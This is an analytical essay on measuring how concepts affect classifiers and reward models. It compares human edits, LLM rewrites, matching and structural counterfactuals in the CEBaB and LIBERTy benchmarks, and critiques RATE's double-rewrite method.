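A small gap between the effect estimates from human and model-written edits is strong evidence that both are accurate if their errors are unrelated, but little evidence if their errors are highly correlated.

Disagreement is more informative. The gap between the human and model estimates can't be larger than their two errors combined, so at least one of those errors must be half the gap or more. ChatGPT's L2 error of 0.47 for BERT therefore implies that the human estimates, ChatGPT's estimates or both are off by at least 0.23 on average. We can't tell which from the gap alone, but the benchmark counts all of it as ChatGPT's error.

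Human and model editors are unlikely to share some errors. A crowdworker may mistype "quiet" as "quite" or accidentally drop a remark about the price, while a language model is more likely to correct the diner's typos and smooth the prose. These differences show up in the gap between the two effect estimates, so comparing human and model edits is a reasonable way to detect them.

Human and model editors probably also share some errors that come from the editing task itself. To hide an opinion about the food, both usually have to delete text, which makes the review shorter. Both also tend to state the new opinion bluntly. And because both start from the same original, they may leave in sentences that no longer fit. If a review ends with "We can't wait to come back", an editor who makes the lobster terrible may well keep that ending, though a diner who had been served terrible lobster would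 be unlikely to write it.

Matched reviews don't have these particular problems, because the reviewers really held the opinions they expressed. But this can make matching score worse when human edits are the reference. Suppose bad food truly lowers a classifier's rating by 1.0 star, but human and model edits both exaggerate the effect to 1.3. An average over many matched reviews that correctly gives 1.0 would be scored as having an error of 0.3, while the model edits would be scored as having none. Generation's large lead on CEBaB could therefore be partly due to errors it shares with the reference. On LIBERTy, where the reference comes from a known causal process instead of human editors, matching did better than generation.

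## What happens when the reference comes from a known causal process?

Nobody knows the full process behind a real restaurant review, so CEBaB's editors had to imagine how each review would have read if the food had been worse. For LIBERTy, Toker and colleagues invented the process. They wrote equations that determine a person's characteristics, had a language model turn those characteristics into a text, and recorded every random number used. They get a structural counterfactual by changing one characteristic and running the same process again.

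### From equations to a text

LIBERTy is built on structural causal models (SCMs). An SCM is a list of variables, each with an equation that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term stands for everything else that influences the variable. Given all the noise terms, the equations determine the value of every concept.

The text is also a variable in the causal model. GPT-4o writes it from all the concept values, a persona and a template. The persona is a set of facts about the writer that aren't among the concepts, such as a hobby or a family anecdote. The template outlines how such a text is organized. Both are part of the fixed background, like the noise terms. GPT-4o isn't given the causal graph.

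Toker and colleagues ran GPT-4o at temperature zero, so it always chose the most probable next word. With random sampling, the original and the counterfactual would also differ by chance, and the model often wrote an entirely new story. The disadvantage of temperature zero is that each set of concept values produces a single, rather generic text. Adding the persona and the template restores some variety.

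A counterfactual then takes three steps, which follow a procedure by Judea Pearl:

1. Abduction recovers the background of the original text. For a real text one would have to infer it, but here it only means looking up the recorded noise terms, persona and template.
2. Action sets the chosen concept to its new value.
3. Prediction recomputes every concept that depends on the changed one, using the old noise terms, and has GPT-4o write the text again.

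### One nurse's counterfactual

In one of the datasets, each text is an interview between a nurse and someone from human resources, and the classifier predicts whether the nurse experiences verbal violence, physical violence or neither at work. In one example, the nurse is a 43-year-old African American man with ten years of experience who works in psychiatry. The intervention makes the nurse a woman, and her department changes to intensive care as a result.

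The two most relevant equations are

department = 0.5·gender + 0.4·race + 0.4 + noise

violence = 0.5·(gender + department) − 0.2·(age + race + license + tenure + seniority) + 0.8 + noise

The results are rounded to whole numbers and kept within the range of the variable. Men are coded as 1 and women as 0. Departments are coded as 0 (family practice), 1 (intensive care), 2 (psychiatry) and 3 (emergency). This nurse has the value 1 for age, tenure and seniority, and 0 for race and license. The noise terms used here, 0.80 for department and 0.35 for violence, are invented, but they reproduce the printed change of department.

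| | Original | Gender changed, department held fixed | Gender changed, department recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department before rounding | 1.70 | (held) | 1.20 |
| Department | 2, psychiatry | 2, psychiatry | 1, intensive care |
| Violence before rounding | 2.05 | 1.55 | 1.05 |
| Violence | 2, physical | 2, physical | 1, verbal |

LIBERTy uses the last column, so it measures total effects. License and seniority also depend on gender, but their values don't change in this example. Whether changing gender changes the department also depends on the noise. If the department's noise term were 1.20 instead of 0.80, the man would still work in psychiatry, and so would the woman, because 2.10 and 1.60 both round to 2.

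GPT-4o now writes an interview with a female intensive care nurse, using the same persona and template. The level of violence appears in neither text and is used only as the label for training classifiers. As in CEBaB, the reference effect depends only on the classifier's outputs, so a classifier that has learned nothing about gender or departments should have an effect near zero, even though the nurse's risk has changed.

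### The datasets and how people judged them

| Dataset | Text | Classes to predict | Concepts | Pairs | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | interview with a nurse | none, verbal, physical | 7 | 1,317 | 351 |
| Disease detection | post on a medical forum | migraine, sinusitis, influenza | 7 | 932 | 311 |
| CV screening | personal statement | not recommended, potential hire, recommended | 8 | 998 | 313 |

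The violence graph is simplified from a study of nurses in Minnesota. The other two graphs draw on medical knowledge and labour statistics. In the disease data, the label causes the symptoms, so changing a symptom doesn't change the disease. The templates for the medical posts and CVs are abstracted from real Reddit posts and personal statements.

Toker and colleagues acknowledge that these graphs simplify the world, but argue that this doesn't matter because a faithful explanation describes whatever the classifier has learned. They are right about how an effect is defined, but arbitrary rules could still influence which explanation methods do well. The violence equations, for instance, number the four racial groups from 0 to 3 and use the number in a sum. Changing a nurse from African American (0) to Asian (3) therefore moves the department 1.2 steps toward emergency care, which no rewriter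 could work out from general knowledge.

Thirteen annotators gave the texts average ratings of 4.79 out of 5 for coherence and 4.85 for fluency. They also rated how likely it was that the same person had written the counterfactual in a parallel world where the concept was different. This plausibility rating averaged 4.44 and was lowest for the CVs, at 4.07.

The annotators found 94.2% of the intended concept values in the texts on average, with 100% in the medical posts and 97.9% in the interviews, but only 84.7% in the CVs. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's filters suppress socially sensitive information. A CV has eight concepts, so on average more than one is missing or wrong. If the missing concept is the one that changed, the reference effect measures the response to a change the reader can't see. The annotators also weren't asked to list other differences between the two texts,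 so a high plausibility rating doesn't rule out off-target changes.

### Order-faithfulness

LIBERTy scores each method on error distance and order-faithfulness. Order-faithfulness is the share of pairs of concept changes that a method ranks in the same order as the reference effects, which turns the ranking condition that Gat and colleagues proposed into a score. Random guessing gets half the pairs right if there are no ties.

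The two scores can rank methods differently. In this invented example, method A halves every effect, while method B's estimates are nearly right but swap the order of the two largest effects.

| Change | Reference effect | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Gender | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Age | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Average error | | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

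Method A would be better for finding out which concept matters most, and method B for finding out how much a concept matters.

Toker and colleagues compute order-faithfulness in two ways. The local version ranks the changes made to one text and then averages over texts. The global version gives each concept a single importance score by summing the absolute average effects on all classes and averaging over the concept's possible changes. It then checks the order of the concepts. With seven concepts there are 21 pairs, so a global score of 0.86 means that 18 pairs are in the right order.

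### The ranking reverses

The comparison covers five explained models. Toker and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and a small Qwen-2.5 on LIBERTy's texts, and prompted Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o to do the tasks without training them. The model-generated rewrites came from Gemini-1.5-Pro.

The five matching methods searched 500 other LIBERTy texts and averaged the estimates from the three best matches. The sampled-match baseline from CEBaB looks for texts with the same predicted values for all other concepts. A softer variant compares the predicted probabilities of those values. The other three compare text vectors, each using a different encoder: a general sentence encoder, DeBERTa as published, and DeBERTa fine-tuned to predict the task's label.

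| Method | Order-faithfulness | Error distance | Violence | Disease | CVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model rewrites | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Sampled-match baseline | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Matching on concept probabilities | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Sentence encoder | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| DeBERTa as published | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
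| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

The last three columns give the error distance for each dataset. Rewrites, which clearly did best on CEBaB, have the worst average on both scores here, but the disease data account for much of this. Rewrites have a lower error than the sentence encoder and the published DeBERTa on the interviews, and are only slightly worse on the CVs. They beat every kind of matching in one case, with an error of 0.43 when the explained model is GPT-4o and the texts are CVs.

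The order-faithfulness of 0.49, about what guessing would score, probably understates how well the rewrites do. When Llama classified the medical posts, rewrites scored only 0.10. If they had really reversed the true order nearly every time, the global ranking based on the same rewrites should also have scored low, but it scored 0.52. A more likely explanation is that many rewrites left Llama's prediction unchanged, so several estimated effects tied at zero and the metric treated the ties as failures. Averaging over three matches makes ties rarer, and the paper describes no such averaging for rewrites.

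The gap is also smaller for some average effects. On the interviews, rewrites had a global order-faithfulness of 0.77, compared with 0.78 for the sampled-match baseline and 0.86 for fine-tuned matching. But on the medical posts (0.48) and the CVs (0.60), rewrites did worse than every kind of matching.

### Did CEBaB reward imitation?

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how CEBaB's reference was made. A crowdworker asked to make a review negative about the food changes the words about food and leaves the rest alone. A language model given the same task does much the same, especially when the text is short and simple. The two edited reviews resemble each other, including in what both fail to change, so a classifier gives them similar outputs. On this view, a low error on CEBaB mostly shows that the language model imitates a human editor well. LIBERTy's counterfactuals don't come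 from editing, so imitating an editor doesn't lower the error there.

This is a strong argument because comparing human and model edits can't reveal errors that both share, and the rewrites lost their lead when the reference stopped coming from editors. A weak rewriter is unlikely to explain the change, since Gemini-1.5-Pro is newer and generally more capable than the version of ChatGPT that did well on CEBaB.

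But Toker and colleagues go too far when they conclude that an evaluation with human edits doesn't assess causal effects at all. If an editor changes one sentence about the lobster and the classifier's rating drops, the edit caused the drop. It's still uncertain whether the edit changed only what the review says about the food, and whether it described bad food as diners normally do. CEBaB's four aspects also don't affect one another, so its editors had no downstream concepts to overlook.

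The two benchmarks also differ in more than the origin of their references. LIBERTy's texts are longer, and its concepts, classifiers, rewriter and pool of candidates for matching are all different. Any of these differences could have helped to reverse the ranking.

### Unknown causes or unfamiliar wording?

According to Toker and colleagues, model rewrites fail because they rely on heuristic assumptions instead of the mechanism that produced the data. In that mechanism, equations determine how concepts affect each other, and GPT-4o turns a set of concept values into a text. Gemini had no access to the equations or to GPT-4o.

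Not knowing the equations is probably the smaller problem. In the disease data, five of the seven symptoms have no effect on any other symptom, so changing one of them should leave the other symptoms unchanged. Yet rewrites did worst on this dataset. The sampled-match baseline also suggests this, because it beat the rewrites on average even though it tries to hold all other concepts fixed, including those that should change with the target.

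GPT-4o's wording may matter more. In the printed pair of medical posts, both versions describe the fever as making the patient feel "extremely warm and very ill" and the headache as a "gentle but persistent discomfort". GPT-4o's instructions include a verbal description of each symptom, so such phrases probably recur throughout the dataset, including in matched posts. When Gemini adds a fever to a post, it uses its own wording, and a classifier may react differently to that.

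The instructions to Gemini could be another reason for the poor results on the medical posts. Toker and colleagues compared four prompts, but only on the CVs. The prompt they chose uses the causal graph to list which concepts to hold fixed (the confounders) and which may change (the mediators). For most symptoms, the graph contains no mediators, and the only direct cause is the disease. If they filled in the prompt directly from the graph, it didn't mention the other symptoms. They may even have instructed Gemini to keep the disease the same. Removing light sensitivity from a migraine patient's post while preserving the migraine would then weaken the effect they wanted to measure.

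### Which prompt was best?

The text of the January 2026 preprint describes the prompt with mediators and confounders as the best, but in its appendix another prompt has a better average score across the three trained classifiers.

| Prompt | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Only Change | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Fix All | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Fix Confounders | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mediators and Confounders | 0.57 | 0.54 |

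The "Fix All" prompt printed in the appendix allows other concepts to change, although the description of the method says that it holds everything else fixed. The prompt lists all the concepts and says that some of them "may require adjustments to maintain logical consistency". If it did fix all other concepts, its success would be surprising, because the reference measures total effects and a prompt that freezes the mediators can only produce direct effects. "Only Change" has the strictest wording, telling Gemini to keep all other aspects unchanged, and it did worst.

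If the printed prompts are the ones Toker and colleagues used, it makes sense that Gemini did best when it was free to adjust related concepts and worst when it had to leave them alone. If the description is right instead, the results suggest that letting mediators vary hurt performance overall. The table is therefore poor evidence on whether rewriters should aim for total effects.

The choice of prompt doesn't explain the reversal on the CVs, though. For the same three classifiers, even the best prompt had an average error of 0.54, compared with 0.40 for the sampled-match baseline and 0.28 for fine-tuned matching.

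### Matching had advantages of its own

The matching methods searched only texts that came from the same process as the reference, with the same kinds of templates and personas, all written by GPT-4o. Toker and colleagues think matching works because these texts come from the right distribution. But it also means that each benchmark favours the method whose texts are made like the reference. CEBaB scores edits against other edits, and LIBERTy scores GPT-4o's texts against other texts by GPT-4o.

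Some of this advantage would carry over to practice. A company that wants to explain its CV classifier has real CVs from the same kind of applicants, and these would be better matches than anything from elsewhere. Someone who studies a new type of text and has few examples would benefit less.

The best matching method had a further advantage because its encoder closely resembles one of the explained models, the DeBERTa classifier. Both are DeBERTa models fine-tuned to predict the same label. The table gives the error distance for each explained model, averaged over the three datasets.

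| Explained model | Fine-tuned matching | Sampled-match baseline | Model rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| T5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

Fine-tuned matching is three times as accurate for DeBERTa as for GPT-4o, and its lead over rewrites is 0.34 for DeBERTa but 0.10 for GPT-4o. If one DeBERTa model treats two texts as similar, another trained for the same task will too, but GPT-4o may not. People mostly want explanations for models they can't copy or retrain, so the GPT-4o figures are probably more useful.

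The success of this method is also puzzling because a sentence encoder trained to predict star ratings had done no better than random matching on CEBaB when it used a single match. Toker and colleagues suggest that an encoder trained on the task learns which similarities matter. Their results for this kind of encoder conflict with the earlier ones, although they describe the two as consistent. The encoder probably did poorly on CEBaB because its estimates were close to zero, but the new estimates can't all be close to zero, since their order-faithfulness for DeBERTa on the interviews was 0.93. It would be rash to recommend the method in general until someone explains why the same idea failed on one benchmark and performed best on the other.

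### How much is just rewording?

A structural counterfactual shares its background with the original, but it isn't a minimal edit. GPT-4o generates the whole text again, and a small change in the prompt can change the wording throughout. Setting the temperature to zero makes these differences repeatable but doesn't prevent them.

The printed examples differ in more than the nurse's gender. The male nurse is called James, while the female nurse has no name. He says he trained as a registered nurse before finding his calling in a more junior role, whereas she chose that role to get into nursing quickly. The interviewer also asks the last few questions in a different order.

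In the CV example, the only intended change is from low to medium socioeconomic status, but the counterfactual CV also credits the applicant with leading teams, increasing client engagement and "a proven track record of delivering results". A screening classifier may well score this version higher, but perhaps not because of her socioeconomic status. In the medical example, the intervention removes the patient's slight weakness, but the new post adds that she struggles to keep up with the "youthful energy" of her niece and nephew.

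LIBERTy includes all of these changes in the reference effect. This is correct by the definition of a structural counterfactual, because GPT-4o is part of the causal model and the intervention caused all of them. But the reference effect is then the effect of changing a concept in GPT-4o's prompt, which isn't quite the effect of the concept itself.

How this affects the ranking depends on whether the changes are habits or accidents. Write the reference effect as

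r = τ + g + h

where τ is the effect of the concept, g comes from changes that GPT-4o regularly makes along with it, and h comes from incidental rewording in this particular text. If h averages zero, it adds noise to the scores of all methods. But g favours matching. Suppose changing gender truly raises a classifier's score by 0.30, and GPT-4o's habit of writing differently about women adds 0.10. Matched texts about women contain the same habit, so their average effect would be close to 0.40. A careful rewrite that changes only the gender would give 0.30 and receive an error of 0.10 for being right. One printed pair can't show whether dropping the name is a habit or an accident.

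Llama's predictions suggest that rewording can account for a large part of the measured effects. Toker and colleagues measured each model's sensitivity to a concept by summing the absolute changes in its outputs across all classes. On the interviews, Llama's sensitivity was between 0.21 and 0.23 for all seven concepts. It was 0.23 for the department, which has one of the largest true effects on violence (1.23), and 0.22 for race, which has the smallest (0.48). We would expect such similar values if Llama reacted mostly to any change in the text and hardly to which concept had changed. An explanation method would then have little to rank, which may be why no method exceeded an order-faithfulness of 0.56 for these predictions.

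Toker and colleagues suggest another explanation for the low sensitivity to race, gender and age in Llama and GPT-4o, which is that developers train such models to ignore demographic information. This doesn't explain why Llama also neglected the department when predicting violence. The explanation fits GPT-4o better on gender (0.59, against a true effect of 1.27) and age (0.30, against 1.15). But GPT-4o's sensitivity to race was 0.72, well above the true effect and the highest of all five models.

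One could measure the contribution of rewording directly. *Compared to What?* (2026) proposes comparing each targeted change with a paraphrase that changes about as much of the text but leaves the concept alone. On MedPerturb, a collection of altered medical texts, only 5 of 120 tests found an effect distinguishable from this baseline. The method can still detect real effects, since it found a clear gender bias in a dataset of short biographies. For LIBERTy, one could have GPT-4o write each text again from a reworded prompt with the same concept values and measure how much the classifier's output changes.

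The size of this movement would also show how much better explanation methods could get. Toker and colleagues take the best average error, 0.34, as a sign that they could improve a lot. For DeBERTa, fine-tuned matching reached an error of 0.11 on the interviews, so the minimum error due to incidental rewording can't be much above that. For Llama and GPT-4o, the minimum could be much higher.

### Keeping the same random choices

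There is another way to keep the background fixed, which allows random sampling and doesn't rely on temperature zero. A language model can pick its next word by adding a random number to the log-probability of every candidate and taking the highest total:

next word = the v that maximizes log p(v) + U(v)

If the random numbers U(v) come from the Gumbel distribution, each word is chosen with exactly its probability p(v). In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) save the state of the random number generator, change part of the input, and generate the text again with the same values of U. Words whose probabilities hardly change then mostly stay the same.

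Suppose the original prompt gives "busy" a probability of 60% and "hectic" 40%, and changing an unrelated concept shifts these to 45% and 55%. At temperature zero, the model writes "busy" the first time and "hectic" the second. If it samples with new random numbers, a text that had "busy" keeps it 45% of the time. If it reuses the original random numbers, the text keeps "busy" 0.45/0.60 = 75% of the time. In this example, temperature zero preserves the original word least well of the three methods.

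*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to texts for which nobody saved the random numbers. Its algorithm infers values of U that would have led the language model to generate the observed text, then reuses them. This inference is the abduction step, which LIBERTy replaces with a lookup. Applying the algorithm to a review by a human diner, though, would require treating the language model as the author.

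*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that such counterfactuals always make the original word more likely than it would otherwise be. In the example, the probability of "busy" rises from 45% to 75%. This is useful for words unrelated to the concept, but it also favors words that express the old concept value, so a change from a strong to a mild headache could be too weak. The two texts can also still diverge, because once one version has an extra word, the random numbers for every later position apply to a different point in the sentence.

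Using the same random numbers also requires control over the model's word probabilities, which commercial services such as GPT-4o usually restrict. Toker and colleagues mention this approach as an alternative. They also mention generating several counterfactuals for each text and averaging the effects, which is simpler and doesn't require that control. Averaging would reduce the influence of incidental rewording, but not of GPT-4o's consistent tendencies.

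### Separating the explanations

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with a newer rewriter, so it is unclear how much of the result is specific to Gemini-1.5-Pro, a 2024 model. A better model might follow the instructions more closely, but it still couldn't infer LIBERTy's equations or the phrases GPT-4o tends to use.

Researchers have meanwhile continued to use model rewrites, sometimes with stricter checks. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with LIBERTy, applies such rewrites to LIBERTy's medical posts and two other datasets. To find out how a language model connects concepts when it makes a prediction, the researchers have it rewrite each text repeatedly, changing one concept at a time. They accept a rewrite only if the target concept has changed as intended and no more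 than one or two others have changed with it. Otherwise the model gets feedback and up to five more attempts. But the same model writes the text and judges the concepts, so the check could miss the model's own biases, and it only covers concepts on the researchers' list. The method also doesn't compare the rewrites with LIBERTy's structural counterfactuals, so it provides no new evidence on whether the rewrites give the right effects.

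Asking people to edit LIBERTy's texts could test the imitation argument. Each text would then have a human edit, a model rewrite, a set of matches and a structural counterfactual, all for the same classifier and concept change. If rewrites beat matching when the human edits are the reference but lose when the structural counterfactuals are, the difference must come from the origin of the reference. If they lose both times, the cause is something else, perhaps text length or the prompt. The data would also show how far human edits are from the structural counterfactuals, which neither benchmark has measured.

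## How have rewrite-based estimates for reward models been checked?

For classifiers, researchers can score an explanation method against CEBaB's human edits or LIBERTy's structural counterfactuals. Nobody appears to have built a comparable benchmark for reward models, so estimates based on model rewrites have to be checked in other ways. Reber and colleagues have made the most careful checks so far, for their method RATE, in which GPT-4o rewrites each response twice so that the off-target changes in the two rewrites cancel out. They set up cases in which they could argue what the right answer should be. They did not use human-written counterfactuals in the main experiments or the appendices.

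### One rewrite or two

GPT-4o is first instructed to rewrite a response with one change, such as making it negative, and to leave everything else the same. It then rewrites its own output under the opposite instruction. Rewriting 25,000 movie reviews in both directions cost about $60.

Write R for the reward model, y for the original response, y′ for the rewrite and y″ for the rewrite of the rewrite. If the original has the concept, the two possible estimates are

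single-rewrite effect = R(y) − R(y′)

double-rewrite effect = R(y″) − R(y′)

If the original lacks the concept, both signs flip. The estimates differ only in that the double rewrite replaces the original with a text that GPT-4o has also processed.

The paper illustrates this with a movie review full of typos. The concept is whether the text starts with a vowel.

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
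|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite: "Great to see some of my favorite stars" | no | no | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite: "It was great to see some of my favorite stars" | yes | no | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite effect of starting with a vowel is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0. The double-rewrite effect is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, as expected, since the first letter of a review shouldn't matter. GPT-4o corrected the typos without being asked, and the benefit of this correction appears as a penalty on vowels in the single-rewrite estimate.

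### When the errors cancel

Let τ be the true effect of the concept, and let e′ and e″ be the changes in reward caused by the off-target changes in y′ and y″. For a response that has the concept,

single-rewrite effect = τ − e′

double-rewrite effect = τ + e″ − e′

In the example, correcting the typos raises the reward by 2.0 in both rewrites, so the errors cancel. Errors of any size cancel if they are equal on average.

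Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite gives the right average effect under two assumptions. The first is that the off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, GPT-4o must be just as likely to correct typos when it makes a review positive as when it makes it negative. The second is that these changes add to the reward without interacting with the concept. This second assumption fails if, for example, correcting the typos raises the reward by 2.0 for a positive review but by only 0.5 for a negative one. The double rewrite would then overestimate the effect of positive sentiment by 1.5.

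The assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and Reber and colleagues present the theorem only as proof that imperfect rewrites can sometimes work. Some violations do little harm. For example, suppose the second rewrite polishes the text slightly more than the first, adding c to the reward. The estimate is then τ + c for responses that started with the concept and τ − c for those that started without it. If the data contain equal numbers of both, the average is still τ.

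### Planted typos

The vowel example comes from an experiment on IMDB movie reviews. Reber and colleagues added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, and varied the share of misspelled words. They scored the texts with FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, an open reward model. As the share of typos grew, both the naive comparison of averages and the single-rewrite estimate showed an increasingly negative effect of starting with a vowel. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

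This is good evidence that a second rewrite removes a large error that occurs in both directions. One of the complete samples in the appendix shows that a second rewrite can work even when GPT-4o corrects only some of the typos. GPT-4o fixed the opening sentence, which it had to rearrange anyway, and left typos such as "aMny ealry reviewers" in the rest of the review. The second rewrite left them too, so they did not affect the difference.

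But the test can't show whether GPT-4o reliably changes the concept, because the expected effect is zero whether it does or not. The appendix contains ten excerpts from this experiment, and three include at least one failed rewrite. For example, when asked to make a review beginning "Up until the last 20 minutes" start with a consonant, GPT-4o wrote "Until the last 20 minutes". Failures like this would shrink the estimate of a real effect, but here they can only make the method look more accurate.

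### A sentiment classifier as a reward model

In another test, Reber and colleagues replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier built on DistilBERT, a small version of BERT. The same estimation method works for both kinds of model, so someone could also score the double rewrite against the human edits in CEBaB, which Reber and colleagues cite as a precedent but don't use.

Reber and colleagues used length as the concept. Making a review longer should barely change the score a sentiment classifier gives it, so the true effect should be close to zero. They selected sets of reviews in which length and positive sentiment were increasingly correlated, from half of the reviews in each class being long to all the positive reviews being long and all the negative ones short. They report a sample size of 9,374, although the counts in the appendix, which exclude texts too long for the classifier,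 add up to about 9,148.

As the correlation increased, the naive estimate rose steeply, the single-rewrite estimate started near zero and became increasingly negative, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

The paper doesn't explain why the single-rewrite estimate drifts, but the drift would occur if GPT-4o made the sentiment of every review a little clearer. When positive and negative reviews are equally common among long and short texts, their errors would cancel. When all the long reviews are positive, shortening them would raise the classifier's score and lengthening the short negative ones would lower it, so length would appear to lower the score. With a double rewrite, both texts would have the clearer sentiment, so the error would disappear.

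The classifier is a more realistic test than the vowels because length is a concept people want to study. However, the expected effect is again zero, so a method that shrank every effect would pass this test too.

### A test without a known answer

The third experiment tests helpfulness, a concept that should affect a reward model's scores. Reber and colleagues estimated its effect on the scores of ArmoRM, another reward model. They used 5,148 answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that people rated for helpfulness, complexity and three other qualities. They varied the correlation between helpfulness and complexity, up to the point where all the complex answers were helpful and all the simple ones unhelpful.

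The effect was expected to be positive, but its size could not be known, so the only possible check was whether the estimate stayed the same as the correlation changed. The naive estimate grew with the correlation. Both rewrite estimates stayed nearly constant, and the double rewrite estimate varied less.

An estimate that is always too high or too low by the same amount would also be stable. None of the three experiments tests whether the double rewrite gets the size of a real effect right, because the effect should be zero in two of them and is unknown in the third.

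### Is length bias mostly an illusion?

Reber and colleagues also applied RATE to several high-scoring reward models. They report standardized effects, which divide the change in reward by a standard deviation to allow comparison between models with different reward scales. The naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment.

According to Reber and colleagues, the bias towards long answers often attributed to reward models may be mainly an artifact of naive comparisons. NCSOFT developed a reward model to reduce several biases of FsfairX, including length. Based on RATE estimates, Reber and colleagues suggest that the improvement on length is smaller than it looks, and that the new model may penalize complexity as a side effect.

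These results show that the choice of method matters, but they compare RATE with the naive estimate, not with a human reference. The naive estimate is confounded, but that doesn't mean RATE's smaller estimate is correct. In the DistilBERT test, RATE found almost no length effect where there should be none. To support the claim about length bias, we'd also need evidence that RATE detects a length effect where there is one.

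The appendix lists eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, along with ArmoRM's scores. Over these eight, the average effect of length is 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with a double rewrite. Eight texts are far too few for an estimate, but one of the complete samples, an answer explaining why shaking your limbs after a stretch feels good, suggests where such differences come from.

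| Version | Words | ArmoRM's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 | 0.113 |
| Longer | 117 | 0.127 |
| Shorter again | 56 | 0.138 |

The single-rewrite effect is +0.013 and the double-rewrite effect is −0.011. GPT-4o lengthened the answer partly with padding, such as "you are engaging in an action that helps to ease that stress". When it then shortened this text, the result was more concise than the original, so the double-rewrite effect compares a padded answer with a concise one.

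Whether this is an error depends on what we mean by length. If length means using more words for the same content, padding is unavoidable, and the small effect may be right. But answers are often longer because they contain more detail. A reward model might score more detailed answers higher, and rewrites that only add padding would not show that.

### Errors that depend on direction

The padding appears only when GPT-4o makes a text longer, so a second rewrite in the opposite direction can't cancel it. The same problem arises when changing one concept always changes another.

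Suppose a reward model gives an answer 0.5 points for being helpful, adds 0.01 points per word, and subtracts 0.3 points for typos. All rewrites correct typos. Rewrites that make an answer more helpful also add 50 words, and rewrites that make it less helpful remove 50. We start with an unhelpful answer of 100 words that contains typos.

| Version | Helpful | Words | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
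| Original | no | 100 | yes | 0.7 |
| Rewrite | yes | 150 | no | 2.0 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | no | 100 | no | 1.0 |

The effect of helpfulness alone is 0.5. The single rewrite gives 2.0 − 0.7 = 1.3 and the double rewrite gives 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. The second rewrite removed the error of 0.3 from the typos but kept the whole error of 0.5 from the length. (As an estimate of the total effect, 1.0 could still be right.)

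In general, if the average error is a for rewrites that add the concept and b for rewrites that remove it, the double rewrite gives

τ + a − b

The formula is the same whether or not the original had the concept. For example, a helpful answer of 150 words with typos would have rewards of 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0 for its three versions, and the double-rewrite effect would again be 1.0. Comparing the estimates for the two groups of originals therefore wouldn't reveal the bias. The comparison would help only if the errors were less symmetrical. For instance, if "less helpful" rewrites didn't change the length, the estimate would be right for unhelpful originals and too high for helpful ones.

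The stability tests can't detect this kind of bias either. Reber and colleagues argue that if the rewrite errors didn't cancel, the estimates would change with correlations in the data. In the example, the errors don't cancel, but because every answer has the same bias of 0.5, the estimate stays at 1.0, twice the true value, when the mix of answers changes.

The paper also compares the reward distributions of the original and twice-rewritten texts. If the rewrites change only the concept, the two distributions should match. They didn't match for sentiment, which showed that the rewrites had changed other things too. But a match wouldn't prove that the rewrites changed only the concept. In our example, the original without its typos would have a reward of 1.0, the same as the twice-rewritten text, even though the first rewrite was 50 words too long.

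In one printed sentiment sample, the original answer lists potatoes, tomatoes and several other vegetables as "popular choices". GPT-4o made it negative by calling them "unpopular choices", then positive again by calling them "unique and exciting options". ArmoRM's scores were 0.109, 0.090 and 0.107, so the estimated effect of positive sentiment is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.018 with two. But the negative version is probably also false, and ArmoRM may have lowered its score because of the false claim rather than the tone. The second rewrite can't separate these explanations because it removes both the false claim and the negative tone.

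### Content the second rewrite can't restore

A double-rewrite estimate can be too small because deleting information is easier than restoring it. In another sample, someone asks for hit songs from the early 2000s, and the original answer lists five with their artists and chart positions. To make the answer unhelpful, GPT-4o cut it to "Here are some songs from the 2000s." When told to make this helpful again, it added a friendly phrase but no songs.

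The original answer scored 0.102, its rewrite 0.059, and the rewrite of that rewrite 0.068. The estimated effect of helpfulness is therefore 0.043 with a single rewrite (0.102 − 0.059) and 0.009 with a double rewrite (0.068 − 0.059). The two answers compared in the double-rewrite estimate are both useless.

In a similar case, an answer about treatments for anxiety was rewritten as "There are pills and talking." On the second rewrite, GPT-4o responded to this sentence as if a user had written it and asked for more details. The single-rewrite effect is 0.117, but the double-rewrite effect is −0.007, which would mean that being helpful slightly lowered the reward.

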